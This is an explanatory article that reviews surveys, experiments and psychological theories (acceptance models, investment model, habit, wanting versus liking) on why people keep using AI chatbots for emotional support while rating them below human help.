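# Why people keep using AI chatbots for emotional support that they rate below human help

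## What is being compared when a chatbot is rated against human help

Emotional support is help with feelings, such as comforting, listening to or advising someone in distress, whether or not it treats an illness. People usually get it from friends, relatives or therapists. A growing number also get it from AI chatbots, programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Many of these users think human help is better but keep using the chatbot and expect to continue. This is a rating–intention gap, in which a person rates chatbot support as low, or as lower than human help, but still intends to use it.

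Suppose a woman lies awake at one in the morning after a quarrel with her sister. She thinks a close friend would help her more than any software could, but the friend is asleep and has work the next day. She opens ChatGPT, types out what happened, reads a reply that calms her a little, and goes to bed. If someone asked her at breakfast, she would say that the friend would have been better and that she will probably do the same next time.

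General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are built for many tasks. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots built for social or romantic company, and people who open them are usually looking for it. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support on general-purpose chatbots often begins with a conversation about something else, such as a tense work email that leads to a complaint about the colleague. They cite a national survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such exchanges made up roughly 3 percent of conversations. Both figures can be true because a person may seek support occasionally and use the chatbot mostly for other tasks.

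The number of people counted as using chatbots for emotional support depends on how researchers define it. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) told survey respondents in seven countries that emotional support included managing stress, processing emotions and personal reflection, so someone who uses Gemini as a diary would count. In *Behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots in Saudi Arabia*, Alsalman, Almaqhawi and colleagues (2026) asked about use for "psychological purposes", which also included looking up mental health information.

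### Which human?

The woman in the example has a close friend in mind. Experimenters can seldom provide one, so they tend to offer a stranger. In three studies reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the human alternative was an anonymous fellow participant, and between 63 and 76 percent of people preferred to talk about a recent emotional experience with the AI.

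The same paper includes a month-long study, run with OpenAI, in which participants could choose a chatbot, a human online or a human in person, and could tick more than one. Before the month began, 82 percent ticked a human for talking about personal issues and only 25 percent ticked the chatbot. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who were not presented with a stranger may have pictured a close friend or a therapist. That seems plausible, but this study also recruited different people and did not ask them to recall a particular emotional event just beforehand. Since a majority chose the chatbot in one set of studies and a large majority chose humans in this one, either figure alone would be misleading.

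The skill of the human matters too. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants read replies to distressing situations and rate them on seven-point scales. When undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, the AI replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy. In a later study the researchers used human replies that earlier work had picked for quality, some of them by trained crisis responders, and the AI's lead fell to 0.18. (The situations changed as well, and half of them were now happy ones, so better writing may not account for the whole drop.)

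*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also used crisis responders in one of its comparisons. Raters found the AI's replies more compassionate, but they were judging replies to somebody else's experience. How compassionate a reply looks to an onlooker is a separate question from whether it comforts the person who needed it.

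Questionnaires more often compare chatbots with a professional. In the Saudi survey, 55 percent agreed that chatbots may not give support of the same quality as a human therapist. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) used two matching questions, one about generative AI and one about "a human professional". None of the experiments above compared a chatbot with a friend who already knows the person, which is the comparison the woman makes at one in the morning. Both Shi and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues list the lack of this comparison among their limitations.

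### What the questions measure

Five measures recur in this literature, and writers slide easily from one to another.

| Measure | Meaning | Sample question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | How far a person believes that using the tool helps them | "I believe that using a chatbot can improve my psychological well-being" | Alsalman and colleagues |
| Satisfaction | How content a person is with support already received | How satisfied were you with the conversation? (paraphrase; 1 to 7) | Shi and colleagues |
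| Preference | Whom a person would choose if both were on offer | "who would you prefer to talk to about your emotional experience?" | Shi and colleagues |
| Intention to continue | A user's stated plan to go on using the tool | "I intend to use GAI to support my mental health regularly" (0 to 100; GAI is generative AI) | *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* |
| Actual return | Whether the person does come back | "How often do you usually share your emotional experiences with AI companions" (0 to 10) | Shi and colleagues |

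*Evaluating a Website on Learning Disorders for Parents and Learning Therapists* distinguishes usefulness, a belief, from satisfaction, a feeling, using scales borrowed from research on why people keep using information systems. The woman could be quite satisfied with her chat and still doubt that it did her any good.

Intention is harder to interpret. Only people who already use a chatbot can intend to continue, but many surveys ask everyone. Only 43.5 percent of the Saudi respondents had ever used a chatbot for psychological purposes, so the rest were reporting an intention to start. Roughly nine in ten respondents in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* used generative AI for something, but only a fifth of the undergraduates and a third of the national sample counted emotional support among its roles. Shi and colleagues also asked people how much they would like to continue the conversation,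 but someone can want to keep chatting without planning to come back later.

Some questions about people's intention to use a chatbot include favourable assumptions. One item in *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of a chatbot for mental health support, reads "Assuming having access, I predict I will use the chatbot in the future". An item in the Saudi questionnaire assumes that a "reliable" chatbot is available. People who agree with that item may therefore be hoping for a better product than the ones they know.

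The sample question for actual return is a stand-in, because it relies on memory and candour. Usage records are better evidence. In research on office software decades ago, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured people's actual use of an email system instead of asking them to report it. Earlier, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, had found a correlation of 0.63 between intention and use at the end of a 14-week period. Squaring 0.63 gives about 0.4, which means that intention was associated with about 40 percent of the variation in use. That is a strong link by the standards of psychology, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

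Intentions also change over time. Ma, Li and Suo (2025), in *Reveal the dynamics of mobile health services continuance intention*, surveyed new users of a Beijing hospital's health app three times, two months apart, and found that their stated intention to keep using it tended to fall. Amat-Lefort and colleagues instead combined users' attitude to the chatbot and their self-reported use into a single score. This score may be useful for comparing countries, but it cannot identify people who think poorly of a tool and use it anyway, because their two answers partly cancel out.

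### How researchers gather and report the answers

Most of the surveys, including the Saudi study, are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers question each person once. The Saudi study can show that people who find chatbots useful also tend to intend to use them, but not which came first or whether something else, such as a general enthusiasm for technology, produced both answers.

The survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) admitted only people with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for support within the past year. That suits a study of users' experiences, but it leaves out people who never tried a chatbot or gave up on one earlier, who probably think less well of chatbots. The 533 respondents were also largely self-selected, since they came across the questionnaire on social media or through community networks and chose to fill it in. Four in five were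 women and about two in five were students. By contrast, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Yam, 2026) reports answers from 3,488 members of a Pew Research Center panel that represents US adults. More of them said that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than said that chatbots help. But people can answer that question without ever having confided in a chatbot, so it is a poor guide to what users think of their own experience.

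A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. In a month-long trial, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with ChatGPT each day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything at all. Dropout can undo some of the benefit of randomisation, because chance does not decide who stays. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the analysis.

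Preregistration means that researchers file their predictions and analysis plan before they collect or examine the data, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as one they expected. Shi and colleagues predicted that people who choose the AI would see no difference in emotional support between it and a human. They found a very small difference in the human's favour and reported that their prediction was wrong.

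Odds and odds ratios come up repeatedly. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If 60 of 100 people in one group choose a chatbot and 40 of 100 in another do, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.67. The odds ratio is 2.25, although the first group's share is only 1.5 times the second's. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference between groups look larger than a comparison of their shares does.

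Cohen's *d* measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, that found an AI advantage of 0.55 over humans in short empathic replies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI reply would score above roughly 71 percent of the human ones.

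### Three patterns that look alike

People sometimes give chatbots a low mark in absolute terms and still report a high intention to use them. The Saudi survey is a less clear example of this than it first appears. Only 30 percent agreed that a chatbot can improve their psychological well-being, while the paper classes 69 percent as having high intention. But the intention score adds two answers, each from 1 to 5, and counts any total above 5 as high, so somebody who answers "neither agree nor disagree" twice scores 6 and is classed as having high intention. Asked directly whether they intend to use a chatbot when they need support, 39 percent agreed.

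Averaged per question, usefulness in that survey scores 2.89 out of 5 and intention 3.17, a gap of about a quarter of a point, with both figures close to neutral. On average, people who gave low usefulness scores also had low intention scores (4.67, where 6 is neutral). A gap between two group averages doesn't mean that many individuals have the same gap, and this one is largely due to the cut-off.

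The woman with the sleeping friend fits a different pattern. She thinks the chatbot is decent and a friend is better, but she keeps using the chatbot. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 60 students and interviews with 14. The students used AI as first aid for immediate problems and relied on people for the deeper parts of settling in, yet they were interested in AI tools that would support them for longer. In the studies by Shi and colleagues, even the people who chose the AI expected slightly more emotional support from a human, by 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, but they expected the AI to be much less judgmental, by 1.93 points. Ratings of supportiveness alone would not explain their choice, because they were weighing other things too. However, they were choosing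 a partner for one conversation, which is different from using a chatbot habitually.

Wenger and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Across four studies, participants chose whether to get a caring reply from a human or an AI, knowing which was which, and chose the human between 57 and 62 percent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard when they read them. Reasons for using a chatbot despite a low opinion of it, such as a friend being asleep, cannot explain this result. Part of the explanation may be that participants chose a source before seeing its reply, based on what they expected, and rated the reply after reading it.

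## Theories of why people continue with a support they rate lower

People who think little of a chatbot but plan to keep using it seem inconsistent, partly because of the theories researchers often start from. Those theories came from studies of office software and online banking, where people who find a program useful tend to keep using it. Theories of close relationships, habit and addiction make this behavior easier to understand, though psychologists developed them to explain things quite unlike a chatbot.

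### Models in which intention follows the rating

The technology acceptance model explains why people take up a computer program by what they believe about it. Its two main ingredients are perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, which is how free of effort a person expects the program to be. Cheung and Limayem (2005), in *The Role of Habit in Information Systems Continuance*, summarise the model. Usefulness affects intention directly and also through attitude, meaning how favourably the person feels about using the program. Researchers estimate the weights (a to e below) from questionnaire answers and expect them to be positive:

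Usefulness = constant + a × ease of use

Attitude = constant + b × usefulness + c × ease of use

Intention = constant + d × attitude + e × usefulness

An office worker who dislikes a spreadsheet program may still intend to use it because it helps with the accounts, but one who also finds it useless should have no intention of using it.

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed questions to measure how useful and how easy to use people believe a program is, and tested them on 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated 0.63 with how much people said they used a program in one study, and 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use it in the other. The correlations for perceived ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, after 14 weeks, perceived usefulness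 accounted for more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a program.

These links are strong, but a correlation depends on how people's scores compare with one another, not on the general level of the scores. If every user rates a chatbot's usefulness at 2 or 3 out of 5 and their own intention to use it exactly one point higher, the averages differ by one point but the correlation is perfect. The constant in the last equation accounts for the difference. A gap between two averages therefore does not contradict the model. Finding many users who rate a chatbot lower than others do but intend to use it more would contradict it.

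Davis also defined usefulness in terms of work. ScienceGate's *Technology Acceptance Model* gives his definition as the belief that a system "would enhance his or her job performance". It is harder to judge whether a chatbot helped after a quarrel than whether a spreadsheet helped with a budget.

The expectation-confirmation model deals with people who already use a program. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted it from research on consumer behaviour. Confirmation is how well the program lived up to what the user expected. Leaving out the constants, the relations are:

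Usefulness = a × confirmation

Satisfaction = b × confirmation + c × usefulness

Intention to continue = d × satisfaction + e × usefulness

Bhattacherjee tested the model on 122 customers of an online bank, and it explained 41 percent of the variation in their intention to continue. Vedadi and Warkentin (2016), in *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications*, repeated the test with 256 American students and explained 67 percent. All five of the model's relations held in both studies, and the weakest was the effect of usefulness on satisfaction (0.227 in the first and 0.252 in the second).

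This model can explain one version of the rating–intention gap. According to Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, even a fairly inferior product can satisfy people if it meets their expectations. If the woman who wrote to ChatGPT at one in the morning expected platitudes and got a reply that calmed her, she would be satisfied and intend to return, while still ranking her friend higher. The model cannot explain why a user who is dissatisfied and sees little use in the chatbot would still plan to come back.

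Vedadi and Warkentin warn against generalizing their result too broadly. Both banking studies concerned a practical tool that people chose freely and did not use for pleasure or out of habit. Banking also differs from emotional support in that customers are not asked to compare the service with a close friend's help, and neither model includes the other options a person had.

### Staying when the alternatives are worse

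In 1976 Caryl Rusbult, then a graduate student in psychology, was driving across the United States when a travelling companion asked why people stick with their partners. Rusbult answered at length with research on attraction, but the companion asked again because none of it explained why people stay (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011, *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes*).

Rusbult found the beginnings of an answer in interdependence theory, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had published in 1959. They separated how satisfied people are with a relationship from how much they depend on it. If outcomes are rewards minus costs, then:

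Satisfaction = outcomes − what the person generally expects

Dependence = outcomes − what the best available alternative would give

People can therefore stay in a relationship that falls short of their expectations, as long as everything else within reach is worse.

This fits the woman with the sleeping friend quite closely. She knows from years of good conversations with friends what comfort can be like, so she rates the chatbot lower. But her best alternative at that hour is to lie awake. She can accurately rate the chatbot below a friend who is awake and willing to talk, and still plan to use it next time because her friend will probably be asleep.

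Rusbult's own investment model adds what a person has put into a relationship and would lose by leaving:

Commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investments

Commitment here includes the intention to stay. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, followed 34 students who had begun dating someone within the previous eight weeks and sent them a questionnaire every 17 days for up to seven months. Commitment grew as satisfaction and investments rose and as alternatives got worse. Ten of the relationships ended. The students whose partners left them had gained relatively little in satisfaction, but their alternatives had declined and they had kept investing heavily. Rusbult called this entrapment. It resembles people's continued use of chatbots they rate below human help, although the evidence for it comes from only some of the ten break-ups.

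Better evidence comes from Rusbult and a colleague's study of women in a much graver setting, a shelter for victims of partner abuse. Poor alternatives and large investments were strongly related to whether a woman stayed committed and went back to her partner. Satisfaction was weakly related or unrelated, depending on how the researchers measured it.

Researchers have applied Rusbult's investment model to jobs, sports and support for public policies, and some of it also applies to chatbots. Rusbult counted time and personal disclosures as investments, so a user who has spent months explaining her family to one chatbot might be reluctant to start again with another. However, someone who stays with a romantic partner usually gives up other partners, whereas a chatbot user can keep all her friends. Interdependence theory therefore probably explains whom she turns to on a given night better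 than it explains a lasting commitment.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that talking to a friend is worth 8 to someone who is upset, that she can reach the friend 40 percent of the time, and that asking costs her 2. This is the social cost of asking: what a person fears from asking someone for help, such as burdening them, being judged or owing a favour. A chatbot is worth 5, is always there and costs 0.5. The expected value of each is the chance of getting the help times its worth, minus the cost:

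Friend: 0.4 × 8 − 2 = 1.2

Chatbot: 1 × 5 − 0.5 = 4.5

A woman might score her friend at 8 and a chatbot at 5 in a survey, yet open the chatbot that evening. If *p* is her chance of reaching the friend, the friend is the better choice only when 8*p* − 2 is more than 4.5, so *p* must be above about 81 percent.

Either a friend's limited availability or the burden of asking her for help can be enough to make someone use a chatbot they rate lower. If asking were no burden, the person would choose the friend whenever she was reachable more than about 56 percent of the time. If the burden were greater than 3.5, the person would never choose the friend, even if she were always available. So a shy person surrounded by friends and an outgoing person who has just moved to a new city may both end up using the chatbot.

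The same calculation applies to a therapist. Structural barriers are outside obstacles to human help, such as price, waiting time or a lack of providers. A waiting list lowers the chance of getting help in time, and a fee raises the cost. Yang, Tavares and Oliveira (2024), in *A New Research Model for Artificial Intelligence–Based Well-Being Chatbot Engagement*, cite a World Health Organization figure that more than 80 percent of people worldwide have difficulty getting mental health services.

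The calculation includes the burden of asking even when nobody answers. If she bears that burden only when the friend replies, asking the friend is worth 0.4 × (8 − 2) = 2.4, and the threshold drops to 75 percent.

It also treats the choice as one or the other, when people can use both in turn. She could message the friend first and open the chatbot if there is no reply. That plan is worth 0.4 × 8 − 2 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 3.9, which is less than the chatbot's 4.5, but it would be better if the friend were reachable more than about 57 percent of the time. If she loses nothing when a message goes unanswered, trying the friend first is always better, because a friend who answers is worth 8 − 2 = 6 and the chatbot is worth 4.5. She could also use the chatbot at night and see the friend at lunch the next day, much as the international students Nourian and colleagues surveyed combined AI with people.

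This makes one sort of user puzzling: someone who values human help more, could try for it cheaply and still goes to the chatbot first. Perhaps asking costs her more than she admits. Or she may not be weighing up the options at all. (Rusbult's students give some reason for doubting that people do such sums, since changes in the costs of their relationships generally had no effect on their commitment.)

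### Habit

A habit is a learned response that has become automatic in certain situations. In *How Habit Limits the Predictive Power of Intention*, Limayem, Hirt and Cheung (2007) argue that people who use a computer system often enough come to use it out of habit, so their intentions predict first use better than continued use.

Cheung and Limayem had tested this idea on 495 first-year university students who were new to Blackboard, a website for lecture notes and course messages. The students answered a questionnaire after their training and then every four weeks, three more times. Each time it covered their intentions and, once they had begun using the site, how often they used it and how far they agreed with statements such as "Using Blackboard has become automatic to me". In simplified form, the relation was:

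Use = a × intention + b × past use − c × (habit × intention)

The last term means that the stronger the habit, the less intention matters. The weight on intention was 0.37 in the first four weeks, 0.27 in the next four and 0.12 in the last four. Over the same period, the last term went from −0.14 to −0.32. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the 0.12 and the −0.14 miss the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance. The students also reported their own use, and course demands may have affected how often they logged in.

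Habit would explain why someone opens a chatbot app at bedtime without having decided to. It seems less suited to explaining a stated intention to keep using the app, which is what most surveys record. In the Blackboard data, though, habit and intention to continue correlated at just over 0.6 both times the researchers measured them together. People asked about their plans may think of what they usually do. If so, a habit could raise someone's stated intention to keep using a chatbot without changing their opinion of it.

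Cheung and Limayem cite earlier research in which behaviour becomes habitual when people repeat it with satisfactory results. Habit may therefore explain why people keep using a chatbot after their opinion of it has declined or a better source of help has become available, but it does not explain why people who thought poorly of it from the start began using it regularly.

*Embeddedness of IS Habits* (Polites and Karahanna, 2013) describes a group of studies that attribute continued use largely to habit rather than conscious intention. Habit had a smaller role in the only chatbot survey covered here, in which Yang and colleagues questioned 256 Chinese users of well-being chatbots. It predicted how much they engaged with the chatbots with a weight of 0.154, compared with 0.253 for trust and 0.464 for intention. A single questionnaire cannot show how these weights change with continued use,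 which is the most important part of the theory.

### Wanting and liking

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually occur together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that they can occur separately. Rats that had lost nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they showed the same signs of enjoyment as other rats when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder without appearing to enjoy it more.

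Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these findings in 1993. It holds that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-react to anything associated with the drug, but does not increase liking. The change can last for years. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

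The theory requires only that wanting grows more than liking, so liking does not have to fall. Critics have often assumed that it must, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame because a figure in their original paper showed liking declining. A chatbot user who fits the theory might give the same rating month after month while feeling a growing urge to open the app.

There are several reasons for caution in applying this theory to chatbots. Robinson and Berridge devised it for drugs and only later came to think that it might also cover some cases of gambling, binge eating and other behavioural addictions. They estimate that even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40 percent become addicted. Wanting, in their sense, is also an urge that cues set off, and a person may be unaware of it, so a survey question about future plans may miss it. In one experiment, cocaine users insisted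 that two buttons both delivered a placebo, yet they kept pressing the one that gave a very low dose. Finally, people can think a friend is better and still enjoy the chatbot. The theory is most relevant to users who want the chatbot more than they enjoy it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found signs of this pattern in 23.0 percent of participants in a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

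Habit and wanting can each lead people to use a chatbot they don't rate highly, but the two should look different in practice. Someone with a habit opens the chatbot without thinking about it. Someone who wants it will go to some trouble to use it, for instance by paying for more messages when the free ones run out. Robinson and Berridge similarly point out that people with drug addictions often show great ingenuity in getting drugs, which is hard to call automatic.

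### Differences between the questions

Much of the gap may also come from comparing answers to questions that don't match. Someone who expects to open a chatbot only twice a year could still agree that they intend to use one when in need. Agreeing that a chatbot can improve their psychological well-being is a much stronger claim. People could easily score a little higher on the first question than on the second without contradicting themselves, and the quarter-point gap in the Saudi survey is small enough to have arisen this way.

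The questions may also bring different alternatives to mind, since a rating question often mentions a therapist and an intention question usually mentions nobody. People may make a comparison even when asked only how useful a chatbot is. Rusbult did not try to measure what her students expected of relationships in general, because she thought they would find it very difficult to separate this from what their own relationships gave them. If chatbot users have the same difficulty, a researcher cannot tell what someone who rates a chatbot 3 out of 5 was comparing it with.

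Sometimes the low ratings and the plans to use a chatbot come from different people. In an invented group of 100, 70 people have never used a chatbot for support, rate it 2 out of 5 and have no plans to try it. The other 30 use one, rate it 4 and plan to continue. The average rating is 2.6, which is below the midpoint, and 30 percent intend to use a chatbot. Nobody in this group plans to use something they think is poor, although the two figures together could give that impression. Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting the people who both give a low rating and plan to use a chatbot.

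This explanation can account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if the two questions were perfectly matched, the woman with the sleeping friend would probably answer as she did at breakfast.

### What each theory predicts

Any of these mechanisms could produce the same pair of answers in a survey that each person takes once. To tell them apart, researchers have to run experiments or follow people over time.

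| Account | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and continuance models | Intention changes when users' satisfaction or view of the chatbot's usefulness changes, and not otherwise | Intention falls when only the alternatives improve |
| Interdependence theory | Use falls when human help becomes easier to reach or to ask for, even if the chatbot's rating stays the same | Use stays the same among people who gain easy access to human help |
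| Investment model | Users with a long history on one chatbot are slower to leave it, and losing that history makes leaving easier | Length of history makes no difference among equally satisfied users with similar alternatives |
| Habit | Use follows times and places, and intention predicts it less well as the months pass | Intention predicts use equally well among new and habitual users |
| Wanting and liking | The desire to return grows faster than enjoyment, and cues such as a notification set it off | Desire and enjoyment rise and fall together in nearly everyone |
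| Mismatched questions | The gap mostly disappears when the same users answer matched questions about the same alternative | A large gap remains and varies with access to human help |

Researchers could test several of these predictions with a group of regular chatbot users. For half of them, someone they know and like would agree to take their calls at night, and nothing would change for the rest. If poor access was the main reason for using the chatbot, use among those who can call should drop within days. If habit was the reason, it should fall more slowly, as calling becomes the new routine. If wanting was the reason, people might make the calls, value them more and still feel drawn to the chatbot afterwards.

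The results could be mixed even for one person. The woman may have opened ChatGPT the first time because her friend was asleep, and the fiftieth time out of habit when she couldn't sleep. The experiment would therefore need to include both new and long-standing users, and to record what they did as well as what they said they would do.

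## Questionnaires linking perceived usefulness to intended use

Researchers who apply the acceptance models to emotional support usually rely on a single questionnaire. People rate their agreement with statements such as "The chatbot helps me manage my emotions better", often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then add up each person's answers to statements about the same belief, so that one misread statement matters less. They use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to measure how well these answers go together. It is 1 when they match perfectly, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

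Researchers then relate the beliefs to intention. Regression finds the weights that best predict people's intention scores from their other answers. Each weight is the difference in intention that goes with a one-point difference in a belief, among people who are alike on everything else in the model. Structural equation modelling treats a belief as something that can't be observed directly and that several answers reflect imperfectly. It also estimates chains of relations, such as from privacy to trust and from trust to use. The researchers choose the direction of each link, and the same answers would often fit a chain that ran the other way.

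### The Saudi survey and its cut-offs

Alsalman and colleagues measured perceived usefulness with three statements, scored from 3 to 15 in total. The average was 8.66, against a neutral point of 9. They measured intention with two statements, scored from 2 to 10 in total. The average was 6.34, against a neutral point of 6, yet the researchers classed 68.9 percent of their 533 respondents as having high intention.

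That figure depends on the cut-off of 5, which puts people who are neutral on both statements in the high group. The researchers call it a "pragmatic threshold" and don't justify it further. The median was 6, the neutral score, so at most 266 people scored above neutral, and at least 101 of the 367 people in the high group scored exactly 6. With a cut-off just above neutral, fewer than half of the respondents would have been in the high group.

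The cut-off for usefulness was even more lenient, because a score of 8, one point below neutral, counted as high. The group averages imply that about 66 percent of respondents scored at least 8, nearly the same as the 69 percent with high intention. The large gap appears only when comparing the average usefulness score with the percentage of respondents who had high intention.

One statement accounts for more than half of the quarter-point gap between the average scores per question for intended use and usefulness. Agreement with the statement about using a "reliable" chatbot, if one were available, averaged 3.34 out of 5. Agreement with the plainer statement about intending to use a chatbot when needed averaged 3.00, which is neutral and only 0.11 above the average for usefulness.

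Some people leaned towards using a chatbot even though they saw little use in one. About 180 people had low usefulness scores, and about a quarter of them scored 7 or more on intention. That is roughly 45 people, or one in twelve of the whole sample.

Most respondents had never tried a chatbot for this and could only report an intention to start, so it is unclear how many of those 45 had used one. People who had used one averaged 7.00 on intention, and the rest averaged 5.82, just below neutral. The article does not give separate usefulness scores for the two groups, so it does not show whether users plan to keep using something they rate poorly.

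The main regression used the full scores, so it avoids the problem with the cut-offs. Each additional point on the usefulness scale predicted a 0.263-point increase in intention. Someone who agreed with all three usefulness statements (12 points) would therefore be predicted to score about 1.6 points higher on the intention scale than an otherwise similar person who disagreed with all three (6 points). Ease of use and encouragement from other people were also associated with higher intention. So was having felt a need for psychological help in the past year, though that added less than half a point. Past chatbot use made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for these beliefs.

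The researchers expected perceived barriers to lower people's intention to use chatbots, but found no link. The barriers they measured were four worries about chatbots: sharing feelings with one, misuse of data, quality compared with a human therapist, and over-reliance. They did not include barriers to human help, such as price or waiting time. More than half of the respondents agreed that a chatbot may fall short of a therapist, but because the four worries were combined into one score, the result cannot show whether those people were less inclined to use a chatbot.

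The published answers to the four questions behind that score add up to an average of 13.32 out of 20, but the article gives 10.68, which is exactly what results from scoring every answer in reverse (24 − 13.32). If that is what happened, a high score means few worries, contrary to the article's description. This hardly affects the finding, because the weight was close to zero (0.009) and would be just as small with the sign changed.

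### Rating therapists higher and intending to use AI

Most questions in the Saudi survey were only about chatbots. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* asked people to rate the same statements about both generative AI and therapists. In April and May 2025, 1,155 students at a university in the south-eastern United States and 651 adults from a national online panel rated twelve possible benefits and barriers from 0 to 100, using three statements for each. The table gives the average scores for intention to use and for the benefits most relevant to the gap between ratings and intended use.

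| Average, 0 to 100 | Students: AI | Students: therapist | National: AI | National: therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 45 | 73 | 53 | 75 |
| Help with relationships | 39 | 72 | 51 | 72 |
| Personalisation | 53 | 73 | 61 | 73 |
| Accessibility | 83 | 50 | 83 | 53 |
| Affordability | 81 | 45 | 76 | 51 |
| Intention to use regularly | 26 | 56 | 37 | 59 |

People rated therapists as giving much better support than AI, but rated AI as much more accessible and affordable. On average, they still intended to use AI less than a therapist. Students' intention averaged 26.04 for AI and 55.79 for a therapist, and the national sample's averaged 36.61 for AI and 58.54 for a therapist. In both samples, the intention to use AI was lower than the rating of its emotional support, the reverse of the Saudi averages.

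Wording probably explains some of this. The American statement was about using AI "regularly" to support one's mental health, whereas the Saudi one was about using a chatbot "when needed". The woman who opens ChatGPT after a quarrel might agree with the Saudi statement and reject the American one. The averages also cover very different people. Among the students, the average was 26 and the standard deviation was about 27 points. Since nobody can score below 0, a minority must have scored far above the average.

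To find which beliefs were associated with intention to use AI, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables that add little to the prediction. They ran it repeatedly on random parts of each sample and kept the beliefs it selected at least 80 percent of the time. In both samples, people who thought AI gave better emotional support and more personal replies were more inclined to use it. Students who thought AI gave better help with relationships were also more inclined to use it. In the national sample, rating AI's emotional support one standard deviation (28 points) higher was associated with an intention about 11 points higher. People who doubted AI's reliability were less inclined to use it in both samples.

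So AI's ratings fell furthest below therapists' on much the same qualities that best predicted who would use it. Both can be true because a student who rates AI 60 for emotional support and a therapist 75 may still be keener to use AI than a classmate who rates it 20.

Beliefs about access were much weaker predictors of intention to use AI. How accessible people found AI did not reliably predict intention in either sample. How affordable they found it did not predict intention in the national sample and had a small negative weight among students (−1.68). The researchers speculate that students who find AI cheap may also have access to campus counselling. Thinking therapy affordable was the strongest predictor of intending to see a therapist, with weights of 6.90 among students and 7.44 nationally. However, it did not reliably predict intention to use AI, so people who thought therapy too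 expensive were not clearly more likely to plan to use a chatbot.

This counts against the simplest version of the access explanation, in which people choose AI because they cannot afford a therapist, but it does not rule out a role for access. Most people in both samples thought AI was easy to get, so that belief could do little to predict who planned to use it, even if nobody would use AI without easy access. The statements also covered therapists but not friends, who may be asleep when someone wants support. They measured people's beliefs about therapy in general, not whether those people had tried to get it and failed.

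The researchers conclude that low cost and easy access may get people to start using AI but do not keep them using it. Their data cannot support the claim about continued use, because they did not follow participants over time and measured intention with one statement for each source of help.

### Doubt and low use among students

In *Chatbot-delivered mental health support*, Rackoff, Zhang and Newman (2025) surveyed 428 students at a public university in the north-eastern United States between February and April 2024, asking about their use of chatbots as well as their opinions. Nearly half had used a chatbot for some purpose, but only 5 percent, or 20 students, had sought mental health support from one in the past year. Among students whose answers suggested depression or an anxiety disorder, 8 percent had done so, and more than half had received therapy, counselling or medication.

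The students rated professional help and help from a chatbot on nine pairs of adjectives, such as useless and useful, each on a seven-point scale. Professional help averaged 5.78 and help from a chatbot 3.40, just below the midpoint of 4. Rackoff and colleagues report an effect size of 1.18. Dividing the difference between the averages by the ordinary standard deviation of the scores gives about 2.1, so the gap is very large by either method.

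They also asked 282 students who had used neither chatbots nor professional services why they had not. Of these students, 26 percent said they did not think a chatbot would help, and 8 percent said this of professional services. Among the 61 with probable depression or anxiety, 38 percent doubted that a chatbot would help and 11 percent doubted that professional treatment would. Cost put off 11 percent from professional help and 2 percent from chatbots. Lack of time put off 21 percent from professional help and 7 percent from chatbots.

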